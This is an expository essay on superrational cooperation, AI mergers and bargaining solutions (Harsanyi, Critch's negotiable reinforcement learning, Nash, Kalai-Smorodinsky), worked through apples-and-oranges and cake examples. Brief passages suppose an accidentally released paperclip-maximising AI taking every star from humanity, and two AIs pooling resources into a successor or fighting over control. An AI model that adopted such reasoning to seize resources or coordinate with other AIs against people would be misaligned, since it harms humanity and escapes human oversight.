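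Agents make better partners when their choices are more strongly correlated. Oesterheld calculates that in a prisoner's dilemma where two players make the same choice with probability 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player gains more than 5/3 of what the cooperator gives up. If they always made the same choice, the other player would only need to gain more than the cooperator gives up.

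The compromise plan benefits all nine other types, including any that ignore the argument. Humanity may still have reason to choose it. If some of the nine always choose as humanity does and the rest ignore the argument, humanity gains 2 from each type that chooses as it does. Four such types are enough to outweigh the 7 that humanity loses by choosing the plan.

Agents with such decision theories do not cooperate with everyone. If one of them plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, and nothing else is at stake, it defects, because its choice does not affect what the rock does. It has a reason to cooperate with the rock only if it expects to meet enough other players who refuse to cooperate with agents that defect against such rocks.

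A cooperative decision theory gives an AI that wants only paperclips no reason to leave a few stars to humans who released it by accident, though people sometimes hope it would. Their decision to release it did not depend on whether it would leave them anything, so it gains nothing by doing so, and it can make more paperclips by using those stars too. A deal would require people who understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its side. Sympathetic civilisations elsewhere might offer it paperclips in exchange for humanity's survival, but they would have to offer more than it could make from humanity's share of the stars, and they could probably do more good with the same resources somewhere else.

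Oesterheld argues, in apparent conflict with this, that a powerful civilisation may have reason to spare a primitive one. He assumes that both civilisations reason the same way and that the powerful one either doesn't know how it ranks among all civilisations or is updateless. The disagreement is then about whether enough other agents would treat a powerful agent according to how it treats the weak.

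A type with little power may have to rely on the others being updateless. Suppose that one of the ten types in the original case controls no planets, and that a different compromise would give the nine others 3.1 per planet and this one only 1. An equally weighted sum of all ten would favour the original compromise, by 30 to 28.9, but the nine that control planets do better with the new one. They have a reason to keep the original only if they are updateless and each began with more than about a 5% chance that its own type would be the one without planets.

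### Finding out what strangers want

A civilisation cannot serve other utility functions without some idea of what they are. Simulating aliens to find out, as in the thought experiment, may be dangerous. If the simulated aliens could reason about humanity, some might threaten to do things that humans hate unless humans served their goals, and the losses might be greater than anything humanity could gain from trade. An updateless agent could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, which would remove the point of making them, but humans probably could not stick to it. Crude simulations seem safer, and they would be enough because humanity only needs to know roughly how common different values are.

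Oesterheld suggests two other sources of evidence, the study of how biological and cultural evolution produce values and the values of humans, especially those who accept superrationality. He cites research in which people imagined how changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting global warming would affect society by 2050. Their support for a change depended most reliably on whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Oesterheld treats this as an illustration, since the finding may not hold up and people may feel differently about aliens. Also, few people on Earth already accept superrationality, and their values may owe much to accidents of history.

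How precisely a civilisation must guess the others' values depends on how those values are distributed. If they fall into a few tight clusters, a slightly wrong guess may help nobody, but if they are spread more evenly, a wrong guess just helps different agents from the ones intended. Some guesses are safer than others even without detailed knowledge of the distribution. Few aliens will care about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care whether at least some other agents get what they want.

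### Unequal partners and smaller circles

In the ten-civilisation case all the players face the same choice with the same payoffs. Real civilisations would not. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post by Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists nine ways in which they might differ. (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's term for cooperation of this kind.)

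| Difference | What varies between value systems or their supporters |
|---|---|
| Frequency | How common the values are among superrational agents |
| Sunk costs and risk aversion | How much they have already invested in their own priorities, and how much risk they accept |
| Salience of cooperation | How readily the idea of cooperating occurs to them |
| Knowledge of others | How much they know about other values |
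| Being known | How well others understand their values |
| Ease of benefiting | How easily others can do something for them |
| Maturity | How far their civilisation has developed |
| Expertise | What they are good at, which is often serving their own values |
| Mainstream bias | Whether they lean towards or away from whatever has high status |

The main danger is that such differences break the similarity the argument relies on. According to CLR's post, they complicate cooperation but don't rule it out, because agents can still be alike in how they choose a general rule, even if following it leads them to do different things. For example, everyone might follow the rule "do whatever you are unusually well placed to do for the shared compromise". One civilisation would then work on something widely popular while another served a rare set of values it happened to understand.

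This works only if agents follow the rule they think they are following. Suppose people with popular values decide not to think very hard about what others want, and simply support whatever benefits most value systems. They may believe they have adopted an impartial rule, when their rule in fact suits people with popular values. People with unpopular values don't have the same reason to choose it, so the popular group cannot expect them to do so. CLR calls this mistake "superrationalizing".

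Compromise works out particularly badly for those whose values are hard to serve. If the compromise plan were worth only 1.5 to one of the ten types, universal compromise would give that type 15, less than the 19 it gets from selfish plans. One remedy, variance normalisation, rescales the utility functions so that rare opportunities to help such a type count for more. Even so, the post accepts that readers may doubt whether humans could get the details right enough to gain anything.

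For practical use, it proposes including only values that people on Earth can observe. Each set of values would start with a weight based on how many of its holders are seriously interested in this kind of cooperation and how influential they are. Participants would then even out these weights to correct for accidents of history. They would mostly do what they were best placed to do, but would occasionally pick a less familiar set of values at random and look for ways to serve it.

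Leaving out unknown aliens need not sacrifice most of the benefit. More participants mean more agents who might help, but as CLR points out, each one also takes a share of everyone else's attention, and working out how to serve three hundred sets of values takes far longer than working out how to serve three. With unlimited computing power, it would be best to include everyone. But humans are better at serving values they know well, and if aliens also concentrate on the values they know, agents with those values will still get help.

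Whether a smaller circle is better depends on how much its plan is worth to its members. Suppose the ten civilisations form two groups of five, and each group has a plan worth *v* to its own members and 1 to everyone else. Each civilisation then gets 5*v* from its own group's planets and 5 from the rest. This is more than the 30 it would get from a universal compromise only if *v* is above 5, so the group's plan must be worth over two thirds more to its members than the universal plan, which is worth 3. With pairs, each civilisation would get 2*v* + 8, and *v* would have to be above 11, which is more than any civilisation gets even from its own best plan.

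## Two AIs that consider merging

The ten civilisations could compromise only by each following the same plan on its own planet. Two AIs that can meet could also build a single successor and give it everything they own. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared their choice to that of two companies deciding whether to trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to make sure that managers serve the owners' interests and not their own. AIs might avoid that problem, because they could check while building the successor that it will maximise the utility function they agreed on. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

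The successor would maximise a weighted average of the two utility functions, using a weighted average of the two priors. Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave one example in which averaging the utility functions makes one of the AIs refuse to merge, and another in which averaging the priors makes both refuse.

### Paperclips or staples

One AI gets 1 util (a unit of utility) if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and nothing otherwise. The other AI has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each, so they have a reason to look for a deal.

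If two AIs merge into a successor that maximises the sum of their utility functions, the successor will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is slight. The AI with the less likely goal then gets nothing from the merger, so it will refuse to merge if it knows the odds beforehand.

Suppose an AI in full control would succeed with probability 0.9 if it made paperclips and 0.6 if it made staples. If the two AIs fight, each has a one-in-three chance of taking control, and the war has a one-in-three chance of ruining both.

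| What happens | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility | Plain sum | Sum with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| The successor makes paperclips | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| The successor makes staples | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| A fair coin decides which it makes | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The AIs can still make a deal by using a fair coin. They pool their assets, toss a coin they both trust, and build a successor that cares only about the winner's goal. Each AI's chance of success is then 1.5 times what it would be in a war. A biased coin would also work if it gave paperclips a chance between one third and two thirds, but the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, is the fair coin here.

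The plain sum favours paperclips, which score 0.9, over the coin toss, which scores 0.75. A gamble's expected utility is an average over its possible outcomes, so it can't be higher than the utility of the best one. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. It can be indifferent only if the two goals tie, which here requires a weight of exactly 0.4 for the paperclip AI and 0.6 for the staple AI.

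At the tie, every coin has a weighted sum of 0.36, including one that chooses paperclips 99% of the time. The AIs can therefore use the weights to justify the fair coin once they have found it, but they need another way to find it.

Such weights always exist if the agents can toss coins. *Proof of fungibility theorem* shows more generally that if every mixture of available options is also available, any Pareto-optimal option maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. On a graph of one AI's expected utility against the other's, the possible coins form a straight line from all paperclips to all staples. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 make every point on that line equally good, and all other weights make one of its ends the best point. Adding a rule for ties, such as "if the sums are equal, prefer paperclips", also selects only an end. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*,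 also notes that weights can identify a flat part of the Pareto boundary, but that the agents may still have to aim for a particular point on it.

The boundary is flat here because the goals are all-or-nothing. Suppose instead that each AI's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, so that each further gain mattered less. With equal weights, the successor would give each AI half, worth about 0.71 utils. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would give about 69% to paperclips. Each pair of weights would select one division, so the AIs wouldn't need to flip a coin. Critch suggests adjusting the agents' utility functions very slightly to curve a flat boundary.

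The successor ends up with only one of the two goals, so the compromise comes entirely from the coin toss, but this gives neither AI a reason to reject the deal. A bigger problem is that the loser may want to back out. If the coin lands on paperclips, the staple AI has no chance of success if it complies and a 0.2 chance if it fights, so an AI that updates on the toss would prefer to fight. If the paperclip AI accepts the toss only because it can predict that the loser will comply, an updateless staple AI complies, for the same reason that it would pay in the counterfactual mugging. Other AIs would need to hand over their assets before the toss, so that the loser had nothing left to fight with.

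### Two guesses at one safe

In Dai's other example, two AIs find an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. Starting tomorrow, they can try combinations for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because their priors differ. They have to decide today whether to merge.

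| Who decides | Value of trying one guess | Value of keeping $1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI separately | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 2 | Try |
| A successor with averaged priors | 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 | 2 | Don't try |

The successor would leave the safe alone, so each AI expects to get 2 utils if they merge and 2.7 if they don't. Both refuse. (The figure of 0.45 assumes that each AI gives the other's guess no chance at all. If each gave it the whole of the remaining 10%, the average would be 0.5 and trying a guess would still be worth only 1.5.)

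The successor can restore both attempts by keeping the two priors separate. Suppose each AI's utility counts only its own dollar and any winnings from that dollar, and the successor calculates each AI's expected utility using that AI's own prior. Trying A's guess then adds 0.7 to A's expected utility and leaves B's unchanged, and trying B's guess does the same for B. The successor therefore tries both guesses, whatever positive weights it gives the two utilities.

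The result depends on the AIs having separate stakes. Suppose that each cared about the total utility, regardless of which AI gained or lost. By A's prior, trying A's guess would still be worth 0.7 utils, but trying B's guess would waste 2. B would think the reverse. With equal weights, each attempt would average −0.65, the same value that it has under the averaged prior. When agents share a utility function, averaging their priors gives the same result as scoring each agent by its own prior. Both AIs would also be willing to merge, because each would rather neither tried than both did.

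With separate stakes, the two attempts amount to a bet. At most one guess is right, so the attempts yield at most 3 utils, while the two dollars are worth 4. Both AIs want to go ahead because each expects to get the 3 utils itself.

### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

A theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 is the usual argument for adding utility functions together. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, review it and the attempts to extend it. It concerns a planner who chooses on behalf of a group, and it has three premises:

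1. Each member of the group ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. The planner respects unanimity, so if everyone in the group prefers one gamble to another, the planner does too.

It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The theorem doesn't say what the weights are.

A planner who thinks fairness makes the coin toss better than both paperclips and staples violates the second premise. The safe causes a different problem. In Harsanyi's setting, every gamble has known probabilities, so the members and the planner all rank the same gambles. When beliefs differ, the same action can be a different gamble for each person. A thinks that trying both combinations gives A a 90% chance of winning, while B thinks it gives A almost no chance.

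Both AIs prefer two attempts to none, but a planner with a single prior may be unable to respect that shared preference. If the planner maximized a weighted sum of their utilities, it would make both attempts only if each guess had a probability above two thirds, and two incompatible guesses can't both be that likely. According to Pivato and Tchouante, the economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ. He later attributed this to what he called spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice only because their different beliefs and different goals happen to cancel out.

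One response is to weaken the third premise. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues required the planner to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the relevant events. They found that the planner then maximises a weighted sum of the utility functions and uses a weighted average of the beliefs. Dai originally proposed this rule for a merger, and a planner who follows it keeps the dollars. Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both what a group should believe and whose interests count, because the first is a question about evidence and the second is a question of ethics.

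A government might well follow Gilboa's rule, because it has good reason not to spend money on a plan that appeals to everyone only because some of them are wrong. But a government doesn't need each citizen's consent to each decision, whereas either AI can refuse to merge. A successor that overrules the AIs' beliefs for their own good has to offer each AI more than the 2.7 that the AI expects from acting alone, and in this example the successor offers 2.

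### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch worked out what a successor must do if its makers, or principals, have different beliefs and want a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each of them judges it by its own beliefs. The successor acts in a series of steps and makes an observation at each one. Critch's theorem says that its policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any observations *o*, it chooses the action that maximises

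w₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[U₂].

P₁(*o*) is the probability that principal 1's beliefs assigned to those observations, given the successor's actions so far. E₁[U₁] is principal 1's expected utility, calculated from its own beliefs after updating on the observations. The terms for principal 2 are defined the same way. Each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability it assigned to what the successor observed, so principals who predict well gain influence.

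The proof has three steps. First, because the successor can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, as in the paperclip case. Second, the proof treats the weights as probabilities in an imaginary problem, where a hidden coin lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 otherwise. If it lands on 1, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts; if it lands on 2, the same is true for principal 2. A policy's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum. Third, an agent that solves this problem uses its observations to update its beliefs about how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule multiplies w₁ by P₁(*o*).

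The hidden coin also explains the error in Dai's averaged prior. With equal weights, an agent in the imaginary problem gives A's guess a probability of 0.45, as Dai's successor did, and trying the guess is worth 1.35. But A's dollar is now worth only 1, because it counts only if the coin landed on A. Dai's successor averaged the beliefs without linking each belief to the utility function of the AI that held it. Critch warns that the coin is a fiction, and that mixing questions of fact and value in this way is usually considered an error.

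*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a cake. A robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it equally between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it. If Alice gets the cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing.

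Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled up to add to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while sharing scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, Bob gets it by the same calculation.

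A robot with fixed weights can't do this. It would give Alice the whole cake when it is red only if her weight were at least 2/3, because 30 times her weight has to be at least the 20 from sharing. It would give Bob the whole cake when it is green only if Alice's weight were at most 1/3. Breaking ties by colour doesn't help, because no single weight makes both choices at least tied for best.

The starting weights matter less than the size of the disagreement. The robot settles the bet the same way whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. But if Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, betting would be worth 18 to each of them, so they would rather share. From equal weights, the robot's weights would then move only to 0.6 and 0.4, and it would cut the cake in half. If Alice and Bob agreed completely, each observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio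 between the weights would never change. Critch recovers Harsanyi's fixed sum as this special case.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests a simple agent of this kind on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two goal squares. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked, while principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square. When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. By then, the ratio of principal 2's weight to principal 1's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of its initial value. When moves could slip, the first one did. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to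 goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how each losing principal would rate its prospects along the way. Principal 2's expectations fell sharply once the agent turned, and principal 1's collapsed at the first slip. These runs illustrate the theorem more than they test it, but they show when a principal might be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell had already noted that the arrangement works only if the principals still honour it after the bets are settled.

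The theorem also requires each principal to know what the other believes and still disagree, which rules out many ordinary disagreements. If Bob expects a green cake because he has seen the kitchen, Alice should change her mind rather than bet against him, or perhaps offer him some of her weight in return for what he knows. The theorem doesn't guarantee that both principals gain, since it allows Bob a starting weight of zero.

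### One sum, fixed in advance

Updateless agents can describe the same arrangement without any shifting weights. Because an updateless agent evaluates whole policies by a prior that never changes, its probabilities can become part of its utility function. Alice's new utility function covers both worlds at once, and equals 0.9 times her utility from what happens if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility from what happens if it is green. Bob's has the numbers the other way round. Adding the two functions with weights of 0.5 gives a single compromise utility function with these multipliers:

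| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| In the red world | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| In the green world | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The robot can use this table to choose its whole policy before it sees the cake. In the red world, giving the cake to Alice adds 13.5 to the sum, compared with 10 for sharing. In the green world, giving it to Bob adds 13.5. The policy scores 27 in total, and the robot never has to revise anything. Someone who watched it only after a red cake appeared would see it weight Alice's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's, and might conclude that its weights had changed.

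This relies on Dai's reading of the prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world. Alice acts as if she thought both colours equally likely but cared nine times as much about what happens in the red world. Treating the disagreement about colour as a difference in goals leaves only the probabilities of the agents' coin tosses, which they agree on, so Harsanyi's theorem applies again. If Alice gives a world zero probability, her utility there has no weight in the sum and Bob gets everything in that world, which doesn't lower her expected utility under her own prior.

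The fixed sum also covers cases that Critch's step-by-step rule doesn't. His model separates the successor from its environment, so nothing in the world can depend on a prediction of what the successor would do after a different observation. He acknowledges that this assumption is unsuitable for a machine that others may copy or simulate. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that followed the step-by-step rule would refuse to pay, while one that chose a complete policy to maximise the sum would pay.

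The arrangement hurts agents with poor priors. Before seeing the cake, Alice expects her weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.82 on average, because she thinks there is a 90% chance that it will become 0.9 and a 10% chance that it will become 0.1. Bob expects the same for himself, and they can't both be right. To an observer who thinks the colours equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each of them, so both would be better off sharing. If Alice gives the actual outcome a 10% chance three times in a row while Bob gives it 90%, his weight becomes 729 times hers.

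Alice gives up this influence voluntarily. She agreed to the policy because it was better by her own prior than sharing every cake. If she updates on the green cakes, she will think she made bad bets and may want to renegotiate. An updateless Alice still judges the policy by the prior that led her to accept it, so she keeps to it even though she now gets almost no cake.

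## Setting the exchange rate between apples and oranges

Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems both lead to a weighted sum, but neither determines the starting weights. Choosing them means setting an exchange rate between what different agents want. In a small example from an online discussion of trade between agents who may never meet, Alice wants only apples and Bob wants only oranges. Alice could make 4 oranges by making 3 fewer apples, and Bob could make 4 apples by making 3 fewer oranges. If both do this, each ends up with one more of the fruit they want.

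Suppose that Alice makes 7 apples on her own and Bob makes 4 oranges. If both switch, Alice gets 8 apples and Bob gets 5 oranges. If only Alice switches, she gets 4 apples and Bob gets 8 oranges. Suppose also that they can make larger or smaller switches, and that the best they can do together lies on the curve

oranges = 9 − apples²/16.

The curve runs from 9 oranges and no apples to 12 apples and no oranges, and it passes through both of the outcomes just described. Each additional apple requires giving up more oranges than the last, and at 8 apples the exchange rate is one orange per apple. Every point on the curve is Pareto-optimal, but only those between 7 and about 8.94 apples leave both agents better off than they would be alone.

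If each agent's utility is the number of fruit it gets, the plain sum is highest at 8 apples and 5 oranges. But a plain sum depends on the units. If Bob's utility function counts half-oranges instead, the sum is highest at 4 apples and 8 oranges, and Alice loses 3 apples by joining the compromise.

### Scaling each utility function before adding

Range normalisation stops the choice of units from affecting the result, but it can leave an agent worse off than she would be alone. It puts both utility functions on a standard scale by setting each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, so it divides Alice's apples by 12 and Bob's oranges by 9. Counting half-oranges makes no difference because it doubles Bob's range too. The sum of the normalised utilities is highest at 6 apples and 6.75 oranges, which leaves Alice with one apple fewer than she could make alone. She would refuse, even though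 other points on the curve would benefit them both.

The result also depends on outcomes that nobody would choose. If Bob could end up owing 9 oranges, his range would double to 18 and each orange would count for half as much. The best outcome would then be 12 apples and no oranges, leaving Bob with nothing.

Oesterheld objected to range normalisation because it neglects agents who are hard to benefit. He imagined one agent who cares almost entirely about a state that is rarely attainable, and another who divides all states into good and bad and can usually be helped. Under range normalisation, maximising the summed utilities mostly benefits the second agent, so the first may have no reason to take part. He suggested variance normalisation as a promising alternative. It divides each utility function by its standard deviation across the available options, so that all the functions have equal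 variance.

Suppose 1 option in 100 satisfies the first agent and 50 in 100 satisfy the second, and each agent has a utility of 1 if satisfied and 0 if not. The standard deviations of their utilities across the options are about 0.1 and 0.5, so after variance normalisation, satisfying the first agent counts about five times as much as satisfying the second. Oesterheld also cited work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who showed that under certain assumptions, variance normalisation is the only normalisation that gives every participant the same voting power.

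However, variance normalisation requires a list of options, and there may be several reasonable ways to list the options on the same curve. If they are spaced evenly by number of apples, the normalised sum is highest at about 6.2 apples and 6.6 oranges, and Alice loses by joining. If they are spaced evenly by number of oranges, it is highest at about 7.3 apples and 5.6 oranges, and she gains. The curve has no duplicate options, so this problem isn't fixed by the proposed repair of ignoring exact duplicates, which would stop anyone from gaining influence by listing an option twice.

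Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which variance normalisation leaves one player worse off than no compromise. Each of two players has two choices:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Utility for player 1 | Utility for player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts selfishly | Acts selfishly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts selfishly | Takes the other option | −3 | −1 | −4 |
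| Helps player 2 | Acts selfishly | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Helps player 2 | Takes the other option | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, the two utility functions have the same variance, so normalising them doesn't change their relative size. Their sum is highest when player 1 helps and player 2 acts selfishly, in which case player 1 loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

Player 1 gets their best possible outcome without a compromise, so no deal can benefit both players. Maximising a normalised sum can still lead to a compromise here. On the apple curve, Alice and Bob do have deals that benefit them both, but maximising a normalised sum can fail to select one.

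An updateless agent might accept such a loss if the same rule benefited it in other worlds. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a distant cake machine, but don't yet know whether it makes strawberry or vanilla cake. The first agent values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the second does the reverse. Each can press one button to get a cake, or another to send the other agent 1.2 cakes. If the flavours are equally likely, each agent expects a utility of 1.5 from keeping its own cake.

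Suppose the agents agree in advance to maximise the plain sum of their utilities. If the machine makes vanilla, the first agent sends its 1.2 cakes and the second keeps its own, so the second gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4, and the first gets nothing. Each agent expects 2.2 from this policy. If they waited until they knew the flavour and then rescaled their utilities to count a cake equally for both, each would send 1.2 cakes to the other, and each would expect only 1.8 beforehand. An updateless agent therefore has reason to keep the original weights even if it turns out to get no cake.

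Treutlein replies that even updateless agents have some prior beliefs, and that the compromise must still leave them better off according to those beliefs. This seems right. Whether Alice should accept 6 apples depends on whether her prior includes enough worlds where the same scaling favours her, and scaling by range or variance does not guarantee that it does.

Oesterheld had considered requiring that everyone expect the same gain. That again involves comparing utilities, so the split depends on the choice of units. Equal gains in whole fruit give 8 apples and 5 oranges. If Bob counts half-oranges, they give about 8.33 apples and 4.66 oranges. Both agents gain either way, so the choice of units matters less here.

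### Maximising the product of the gains

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose that point is 7 apples for Alice and 4 oranges for Bob. If Alice gets *a* apples, she gains *a* − 7 and Bob gains 5 − *a*²/16. The product is highest when 3*a*² − 14*a* − 80 = 0, which gives *a* = 8. Each agent then gains one fruit, as in the original example.

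| Apples | Oranges | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product | Product if Bob counts half-oranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 5.48 | 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8.5 | 4.48 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.45 |

Doubling Bob's utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to his utility function makes no difference either, because the constant cancels when we subtract the disagreement point.

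Nash's solution is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, or axioms:

1. Nobody does worse than they would without a deal.
2. The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
3. Changing the units or the zero point of a utility function does not change the outcome.
4. Swapping the agents' names only swaps their payoffs. This is the symmetry axiom, which Treutlein calls anonymity.
5. Removing outcomes that the rule did not pick does not change its choice. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

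The curve shows why these conditions lead to the product. Suppose Alice and Bob could divide a total gain of 2 however they liked. By Pareto optimality they would divide all of it, and by symmetry each would get 1. The curve touches the edge of this larger set of outcomes where both gains are 1, and otherwise lies inside it. Restricting the choice to the curve therefore removes only outcomes that the rule did not pick, so by the fifth axiom the choice stays the same. For any other curve, the third axiom lets us change the units so that both gains at the Nash solution equal 1, and the same argument applies.

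Treutlein also discusses a replacement for the fifth axiom, due to the economist Terje Lensberg. It requires that if some agents' payoffs are fixed and the others renegotiate over what remains, they get the same payoffs as before. With more than two agents, this may be easier to accept than a condition about missing options, and it leads to the same solution.

The Nash solution also determines the weights of a compromise utility function. Let *x* and *y* be the two gains at the solution. A tiny move along the curve changes them by d*x* and d*y*, and the product by *y* d*x* + *x* d*y*. At the highest product this change is zero. Dividing by *xy* gives

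d*x*/*x* + d*y*/*y* = 0.

The same condition maximizes the weighted sum U_A/*x* + U_B/*y* on the curve, so each agent's weight is one divided by its gain. If both agents count whole fruit, both weights are 1. If Bob counts half-oranges instead, his gain doubles to 2 and his weight falls to ½, which cancels the change in units.

The agents have to solve the bargaining problem to find the weights, but can then use the weights to act separately. In another of Treutlein's examples, one agent has 10 units of a resource and the other has 5. Each unit that either agent spends on the first agent's goal is worth 1 to the first agent. The second agent's goal has diminishing returns, so *r* units from either agent are worth √(2*r*) to the second.

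If both agents are selfish, the first gets a utility of 10 and the second gets about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends the same amount, about 1.85 units, on the second agent's goal, even though one has twice the resources of the other. They spend the rest on the first agent's goal, which raises their utilities to about 11.31 and 3.84. The weights on their utilities are about 0.76 and 1.47. With those weights, each agent can calculate on its own that it should stop spending on the second agent's goal at 1.85 units.

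### If Bob has no use for more oranges

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain that agent could get, with the fraction as high as possible. On the apple curve, Alice's best outcome is 12 apples and Bob's is 9 oranges, each 5 more than they would get alone. Equal fractions therefore mean equal gains, and the solution is again 8 apples and 5 oranges.

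Armstrong proposed a third rule in 2013. It sets each agent's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the agent's best outcome, then maximises the sum. Because both of the largest possible gains are 5, this rule also picks 8 apples and 5 oranges. The three rules differ if Bob has no use for more than 5.5 oranges:

| Rule | No limit on useful oranges | Bob can use at most 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
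| Nash | 8 apples, 5 oranges | 8 apples, 5 oranges |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8 apples, 5 oranges | 8.53 apples, 4.46 oranges |
| Armstrong's sum | 8 apples, 5 oranges | 7.48 apples, 5.5 oranges |

The limit reduces Bob's largest possible gain from 5 to 1.5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, his gain must now be three tenths of Alice's, so he gets less. (If an agent's best outcome must also leave the other no worse off, the solution changes less, to about 8.13 apples and 4.87 oranges.) Under Armstrong's rule, each orange now counts for more because it is a larger fraction of what Bob could gain, so he gets all the oranges he can use. The Nash solution stays the same because the limit only affects other outcomes.

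Supporters of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution think that an agent with better prospects should do better in the bargain. Bob benefits under their rule if his appetite grows, while under Nash's rule he gets 5 oranges either way. Treutlein rejects this idea of fairness, since comparing fractions of different goals doesn't make the goals comparable. Treutlein also thinks the axioms needed to extend the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to more than two agents look contrived.

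Another problem is how much weight to give a goal that several agents share. Suppose two of three agents want the same thing, and the group has a surplus of 1 to divide between that goal and the third agent's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains, and it gives two thirds to the shared goal because that goal's gain appears in the product twice. Treutlein prefers the Nash result, since two agents with separate goals would also receive two thirds between them.

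More strangely, Armstrong's sum can give everything to an agent who starts with only slightly more than the other. Suppose Alice owns 5.1 units of a resource and Carol owns 4.9, and both value every unit equally. The most that Alice could gain is Carol's 4.9, and the most that Carol could gain is Alice's 5.1. Each unit is therefore a slightly larger fraction of Alice's possible gain than of Carol's, so the sum is highest when Alice gets everything. If Carol had owned slightly more than Alice, Carol would have got everything instead. Alice would therefore have reason to turn down a windfall for both of them if Carol's share was large enough to put Carol ahead.

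Armstrong defended this rule by arguing that an agent who does not yet know whom it will face might expect to gain more from the deals that favour it than it loses from the others. A critic in the discussion imagined that Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who owns slightly more than she does, or Dave, who owns almost nothing. Alice is then as likely to lose everything as to gain very little. The defence works only for an agent who knows very little about its possible partners. Treutlein adds that the Nash solution can also account for such uncertainty if the agents bargain over expected utilities.

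### Supply and demand

The online discussion that introduced the apples and oranges also derived the Nash solution from a kind of market. Let *p* be the price of an apple in oranges. The derivation looks for an outcome that meets two conditions at some price:

1. The books balance, meaning that the two agents' gains have the same value. If Alice gains *x* apples and Bob gains *y* oranges, then *px* = *y*.
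2. No other available outcome has a higher total value at that price.

At 8 apples and 5 oranges, both conditions hold with a price of one orange per apple. In general, only the Nash solution can meet both conditions. Take any other outcome that benefits both agents, with gains *x′* and *y′*. By the second condition, *px′* + *y′* is at most *px* + *y*, which equals 2*y* by the first condition. Replacing *p* with *y*/*x* and dividing by *y* gives

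*x′*/*x* + *y′*/*y* ≤ 2.

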